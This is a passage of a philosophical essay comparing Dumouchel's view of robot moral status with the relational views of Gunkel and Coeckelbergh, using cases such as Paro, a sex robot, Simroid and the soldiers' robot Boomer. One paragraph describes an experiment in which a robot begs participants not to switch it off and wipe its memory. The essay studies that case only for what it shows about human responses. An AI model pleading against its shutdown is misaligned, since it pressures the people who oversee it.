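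The other project is a sex robot with a setting for simulated rape. Dumouchel, who wrote this part of the article, points out that calling the act fake lets people defend it by saying it hurts nobody. He objects that such a robot encourages rape and makes it banal. Damiano, who wrote the next part, goes further and argues that the robot invites its user to commit rape, not just simulate it, because the act takes place in a social setting and people tend to interact with social robots as partners. She concludes that raping a robot is still rape, "the violation of an agent", even if the robot doesn't react as a human would. Each author took responsibility for the final form of their own parts, but they planned the article together and both approved it, so Dumouchel can't simply disown the phrase.

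Taken literally, the phrase implies that the robot is a victim and therefore a moral patient. That conflicts with the argument Dumouchel published a year later, since it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a machine that has no needs or interests. The word "agent" doesn't help, because in the same article he uses it for a car that breaks down, and kicking a car is not assault. Rape is sex without consent, and a robot that wants nothing cannot consent, so the literal reading would also make every use of a sex robot rape, not only the use that the article condemns.

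Damiano's reasons fit another reading better. They concern how the user sees the robot and what kind of act he takes part in, and don't mention the robot suffering or losing anything. On this reading, the wrong lies in the practice of rehearsing a crime with a partner who plays the victim. Laws against desecrating graves similarly don't depend on the dead feeling anything. A government could ban the robot without giving it a right, and Dumouchel could still dismiss robot rights as long as he took "violation of an agent" to describe what the act means to the person who commits it.

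On this reading, however, the case against the robot depends partly on how it affects people. Dumouchel says that it encourages rape but cites no evidence, and a manufacturer could claim that it gives dangerous men a harmless outlet. Synthetic ethics would normally test this by experiment, which here would mean building the robot and giving it to users. The article condemns the robot without any such test. Dumouchel and Damiano could say that rehearsing rape is wrong whatever its consequences. Many people would agree, but Dumouchel and Damiano would be bringing that moral judgement to the case rather than learning it from studying robots.

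### The stuffed toy

If a robot could be wronged just because it takes part in a social relation, many other things might have moral status too. DeLancey raises a version of this objection to the book's account of emotion. He quotes a sentence comparing the experience people will share with emotional robots to the experience they have with pets, or a child has with a stuffed toy. He says a dog's emotions are enough for us to owe it some moral respect. But if an emotion is something two parties do together, then having an emotion just means being one of those parties. The book's comparison suggests that a stuffed toy can also be a party to an emotion, so we would owe the toy respect. DeLancey thinks this reduces the account to absurdity.

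Dumouchel could deny that the toy bear takes part in affective coordination, which needs two parties that respond to each other, because the bear does nothing when a child hugs it. The book compares experiences, which may feel alike to the child even if only one of them is a real exchange. But this reply doesn't cover Paro, which does respond when someone strokes it and so would still have a claim to respect.

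Dumouchel's better option is to deny that something deserves respect because it has emotions. That inference is plausible if an emotion is something the dog feels, because a frightened dog is badly off. It is much less plausible if "having an emotion" only means taking part in an exchange, since a thing can do that without being well or badly off. If moral status depends on needs, people owe the dog respect because its life can go badly for it, and neither the bear nor Paro has such a life. In the 2022 interview, Dumouchel drew a similar line between beings that can make us the object of their attention, such as people and animals, and things that cannot, such as chairs and pens. He also said that a robot has no gaze of its own, so robots belong in the second group.

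The reply works, but it brings him close to DeLancey's view that only sentient or living beings deserve moral respect. Both men would decide whether the dog deserves respect by considering the dog itself. Affective coordination could still explain why people grow fond of Paro, and perhaps why mistreating it might be bad for them, but it would have no bearing on whether anyone can wrong Paro.

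## How his view differs from Coeckelbergh's and Gunkel's

In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) take a relational approach to moral status. They argue that people first respond to a dog or a robot as someone or as something, and only afterwards find in it the properties that justify their response. They therefore think it is a mistake to start from a robot's properties, as in the argument that nobody can wrong Paro because it has no needs.

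Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, counts Dumouchel and Damiano among the philosophers who have taken this "relational turn". But the passages he quotes from their book are about robots as a new social species and emotions as something that happens between individuals, not about moral status. Damiano and Dumouchel's 2018 article refers to Coeckelbergh only once, when Damiano cites his book *Growing Moral Relations* in saying that robots can be an occasion for moral growth. Dumouchel doesn't discuss the relational theory of moral status there, so most of the contrasts between him and its defenders are inferences from what each side says about robots.

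### Coeckelbergh's doubts about properties

On the properties approach, someone might argue that a dog has moral status because it can suffer and anything that can suffer has moral status. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, doubts both premises, because nobody can observe another creature's suffering directly and nobody has a "Book of Values" that lists which properties confer status. He thinks a further difficulty would remain even if philosophers could remove these doubts. People who keep Paro, or a robot dinosaur called Pleo, usually know it is a machine, yet they stroke it, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care not to drop it. A defender of the properties approach can tell them they are being childish, but that doesn't explain why they do it.

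Coeckelbergh looks at the relation between the robot and the person judging it. He doesn't simply list the robot's relations instead of its properties, because such a list would be another abstract description that he could doubt in the same way. By the time a nursing-home resident wonders what she owes Paro, she already has the words "machine" and "companion", and the staff may have encouraged her fondness or laughed at it. She may also live in a culture where people have long defined humans by contrast with machines. Coeckelbergh calls such things the conditions of possibility of ascribing moral status. Nobody can set them all aside and see the robot as it is in itself. He therefore expects people's views of robots to change only if their ways of living and talking change, which philosophers can't bring about by argument alone.

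None of this commits Coeckelbergh to robot rights. He doubts that people will ever have the kind of ethical relation with robots that they can have with one another. He also raises the possibility that machines can never be true companions because they are not vulnerable as we are, which is close to what Dumouchel says. If an elderly woman is already attached to her Paro, Coeckelbergh would rather discuss that attachment than the seal's "moral standing". Dumouchel, who also prefers to judge robots case by case, would probably do the same.

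The doubts about properties are weaker than they look. Coeckelbergh accepts Steve Torrance's remark that demanding certainty about other minds is itself Cartesian, but answers that people who live with another being already know it, mostly in ways they don't put into words. If they can know it without being certain, a defender of the properties approach doesn't need certainty either. Müller points to research on whether fish feel pain, and says we should settle such questions by looking for the theory that best explains a creature's behaviour and inner structure. The researchers may be wrong, but their theory is better evidence about a fish than an angler's feelings towards it.

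### Gunkel and the face of the robot

Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that responsibility begins when the "face" of another person makes a demand on me, before I have worked out what that person is. Levinas applied this only to humans, but Gunkel drops the restriction and holds that "anything might take on a face" (quoted in Barrow, 2022, *Thinking unwise*).

In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel applies the idea to robots that will feed and bathe people and keep them company at home. He thinks people decide who belongs to the moral community rather than discovering it, so treating a care robot as a mere tool is also a decision. People once excluded slaves, women and foreigners in the same way, and had criteria to justify it. Gunkel therefore insists on asking whether robots should have rights, although he finds neither answer comfortable. Treating the robots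 as tools would create a new class of servants, while granting them rights would require people to rethink much of what they believe about ethics and themselves.

One of Gunkel's examples is Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student hurts it. Most people would say it isn't really in pain. Gunkel replies that nobody can observe pain in another being and, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that nobody has settled what pain is. He adds that engineers who built a robot able to feel pain, in order to prove that robots can have rights, might violate those rights in the process. Dumouchel faces this problem too, because he thinks we owe a machine nothing until it has interests of its own, and its makers might harm it before they noticed that it had any. This risk is a reason to be careful about building such machines, but it doesn't support the view that moral status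 comes from relations.

Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the relational approach is really a properties approach, because how people relate to a thing depends on what the thing is like. Preschool children were gentler with the robot dog AIBO than with a stuffed dog, which supports him up to a point, since AIBO could move and respond. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties, but are concerned with how properties appear to people within a relation. They argue that the properties approach is itself really relational, because people project these properties onto a thing after they have responded to it.

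That may be true of a man who loves his dog and then decides it has a rich inner life, but not of a cook who has boiled lobsters alive for years and stops after reading that they probably feel pain. The cook's relation to lobsters changed because of what he learned about them.

### Where Dumouchel parts from them

Dumouchel uses relations to explain how emotions take shape and how something becomes a social agent. When a driver shouts at her broken-down car, Dumouchel would say that she is now dealing with an agent, but not that she owes it anything. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh use relations to explain moral status. They therefore connect whether a machine can be someone's partner with whether anyone can wrong it, two questions that Dumouchel can keep separate.

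Dumouchel and Gunkel also disagree about whether rights for machines are worth discussing. Dumouchel calls the debate meaningless, while Gunkel criticises people who rule out such rights in advance. This criticism applies to Dumouchel's word "meaningless" but not to his 2019 argument, in which he starts from what machines lack and allows that they might one day have it. Coeckelbergh's position is somewhere between theirs. He and Gunkel write in their joint chapter that he has emphasised the moral standing of machines less than Gunkel has. His interest in how a particular woman lives with a particular robot also seems closer to Dumouchel's approach than to Gunkel's.

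The body matters much more to Dumouchel than to Coeckelbergh or Gunkel. He told Huby and Ervas that a robot falls over if someone kicks it, whereas a program is unaffected when the computer in front of its user breaks. He also said that an artificial system "lives" within its model of the world, so if the model doesn't include earthquakes, the system carries on during one as if nothing had happened. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh apply their approach to AI systems as well as robots, and even to rivers and forests. They judge a thing by the part it plays in people's lives. Coeckelbergh does want philosophers to pay attention to bodily encounters, such as the feeling that a humanoid robot is present in the room or is watching. This resembles the presence that Dumouchel and Damiano expect of a substitute, but Coeckelbergh doesn't make it a condition of moral status. He could therefore grant some standing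 to a companion that existed only as a voice on the telephone, which Dumouchel could not count as a substitute.

Finally, Dumouchel says that talking about robots in ethical terms hides political questions, whereas Gunkel and Coeckelbergh follow Levinas in wanting ethics to be "first philosophy". The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also argue that powerful groups have dictated who has moral standing, and hope the relational approach will help people challenge colonial, patriarchal and technocratic power. But they are mainly concerned with the power to exclude others from moral standing, while Dumouchel is concerned with the power of the companies that own the machines.

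Suppose a company designs a robot that makes its owner feel responsible for it, and then charges her every month to keep it "alive". If the robot's moral status comes from its relation with her, the company profits from an obligation it helped to create. Dumouchel's suspicion of ethical talk seems justified here. Coeckelbergh could criticise the company too, since he thinks technology and social arrangements shape how people see robots. But he would have to explain why this relation is bad even though the owner values it.

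### How people treat robots

Researchers can test whether people respond socially to machines regardless of what they believe about them. Gunkel describes an experiment in which Bartneck and colleagues had people work with a robot on a task and then asked them to switch it off and wipe its memory. The robot, whose programming was no more sophisticated than a basic chatbot's, begged them not to. The participants hesitated considerably, and Gunkel suggests that the situation made them consider, or come close to considering, whether the robot had a right to go on existing.

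The participants may have hesitated for other reasons. Some people dislike destroying a working machine, and begging is unpleasant to hear even from a loudspeaker. Dumouchel would also expect them to hesitate, because once a robot resists being switched off, people have to deal with it as an agent rather than just use it. The experiment therefore supports the view that people respond socially to simple machines, but it doesn't favour Gunkel's explanation over Dumouchel's.

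In her part of the 2018 article, Damiano reports studies finding that children, teenagers, adults and elderly people tend to place social robots between the usual categories, as neither alive nor not alive, or, in Turkle's phrase, as "alive enough". One of these studies looked at online discussion forums about the robot dog AIBO, whose members presumably liked such robots more than most people do. Damiano concludes that robots could help scientists study what people think is distinctive about humans. Later in the article, she argues from the way people see robots that raping one is still rape.

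Things other than robots can also produce this kind of response. Müller cites a 1944 study in which Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly as persons.

Findings like these are useful to anyone who makes rules for robots. For example, a hospital that told its patients to regard a care robot as mere equipment would be asking them to act against a strong tendency. But even complete findings about how people treat robots couldn't show how people ought to treat them, or whether a robot has a claim on anyone, because people would hesitate in the same way before a machine that felt nothing.

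### Pencils and military robots

Müller bases an objection on this gap. He likes good pencils and expects other people to treat them with care. If feeling responsible for something were enough to give it moral status, his pencils would have moral status, which he considers close to absurd. Even if a whole society worshipped pencils, it could ask visitors to respect its customs, but the visitors wouldn't have to conclude that pencils have moral status. Likewise, if a society thought that red-haired women lacked moral status, nobody should conclude that the society was right.

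Barrow adds that the relational approach gives people too little guidance. A group of soldiers became so attached to a military robot called Boomer that they gave it a funeral and two medals. People who had never worked with Boomer had no such relation with it and might have seen it as just one machine among many. Barrow asks how a relationist could justify condemning a stranger who mistreated a family's robot.

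Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that moral status doesn't depend on what an individual happens to feel. Coeckelbergh argues that it becomes a social fact once a community has established it through its language and practices. Both also adopt Robert Scott's idea that relativism can mean having standards that people must set together and keep renewing, rather than having none. This answers the case of the man who loves his pencils, and perhaps that of the stranger, if he belongs to the same community as the family, but not that of the pencil-worshippers. It also makes slavery harder to condemn, because the low status of slaves was a social fact too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh certainly want to condemn it, but they need a reason to say that the slave-owning community was wrong, and the obvious reason is what slavery did to the slaves.

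Levinas gives them a better reply. If the moral demand comes from the other person, a slave makes a claim on his owner even if nobody acknowledges it, so how people treat him doesn't determine what they owe him. But a relationist who says this needs to distinguish beings that really make a demand from things that only seem to, such as Simroid crying out in the dentist's chair. The natural way to do so is to ask whether the drill hurts Simroid, which is a question about its properties.

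Müller's objection mostly doesn't apply to Dumouchel, who doesn't infer from people's fondness for Paro that they owe it anything. He does accept that how people deal with a machine helps determine whether it is a social partner, but that claim is much less risky, since being someone's partner in a conversation may consist largely in how the two deal with each other. The objection does count against Damiano's claim about rape, if she means it literally, because she bases it on how users perceive robots.

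Dumouchel could also accept Müller's account of why people should be careful with pencils and teddy bears. Stepping on somebody's teddy bear is wrong because the owner has moral status, while the bear has only a "derived moral status". A nurse who threw away a resident's Paro would wrong the resident, and the stranger who mistreated a family's robot would wrong the family. He could therefore answer Barrow's question without giving the robot any claim of its own.

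### Whether there is anyone to have rights

Müller also doubts that present AI systems typically contain an individual that could have moral status. He argues that engineers are trying to build systems that work, not artificial individuals, and that intelligent behaviour in these systems comes from many parts acting together. Such systems often have no particular body, identity or self. If someone proposed rights for a search engine, for example, it would be hard to say whether they belonged to the program, the computers running it or each separate search.

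This is very close to Dumouchel's point about individual embodiment, though he uses it mainly to explain why nobody can hold such systems responsible. Müller's point also covers moral patients, which fits Dumouchel's view that the world must matter to a moral patient as an individual. But the objection adds little to Dumouchel's case against rights for Paro. Müller grants that identity is easier to establish for physical robots, and each Paro is plainly a single robot seal in one place. Dumouchel's case therefore has to rest on Paro's lack of needs.

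A relationist might reply that relations themselves pick out individuals. Barrow points out that the many robots of Boomer's model would not all have received the same treatment. Coeckelbergh makes a related point using the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who wrote about being looked at by his cat and insisted that he meant one real cat, not a symbol of all cats. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers should consider encounters with particular robots in the same way. A relationist could add that people can owe something to a river or a forest, though neither is an individual the way a cat is. Dumouchel can't easily dismiss this comparison, because he accepts that an endangered species counts for its own sake.

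The reply works well for Boomer, since the soldiers could point to the machine they were mourning. It works less well for a companion program. A man might talk every evening to what he regards as one friend, while the same software holds thousands of other conversations. Its owner might then replace it overnight with a new version under the old name. If the man noticed nothing, his side of the relation would continue as before, but that wouldn't show he was still talking to the same friend.
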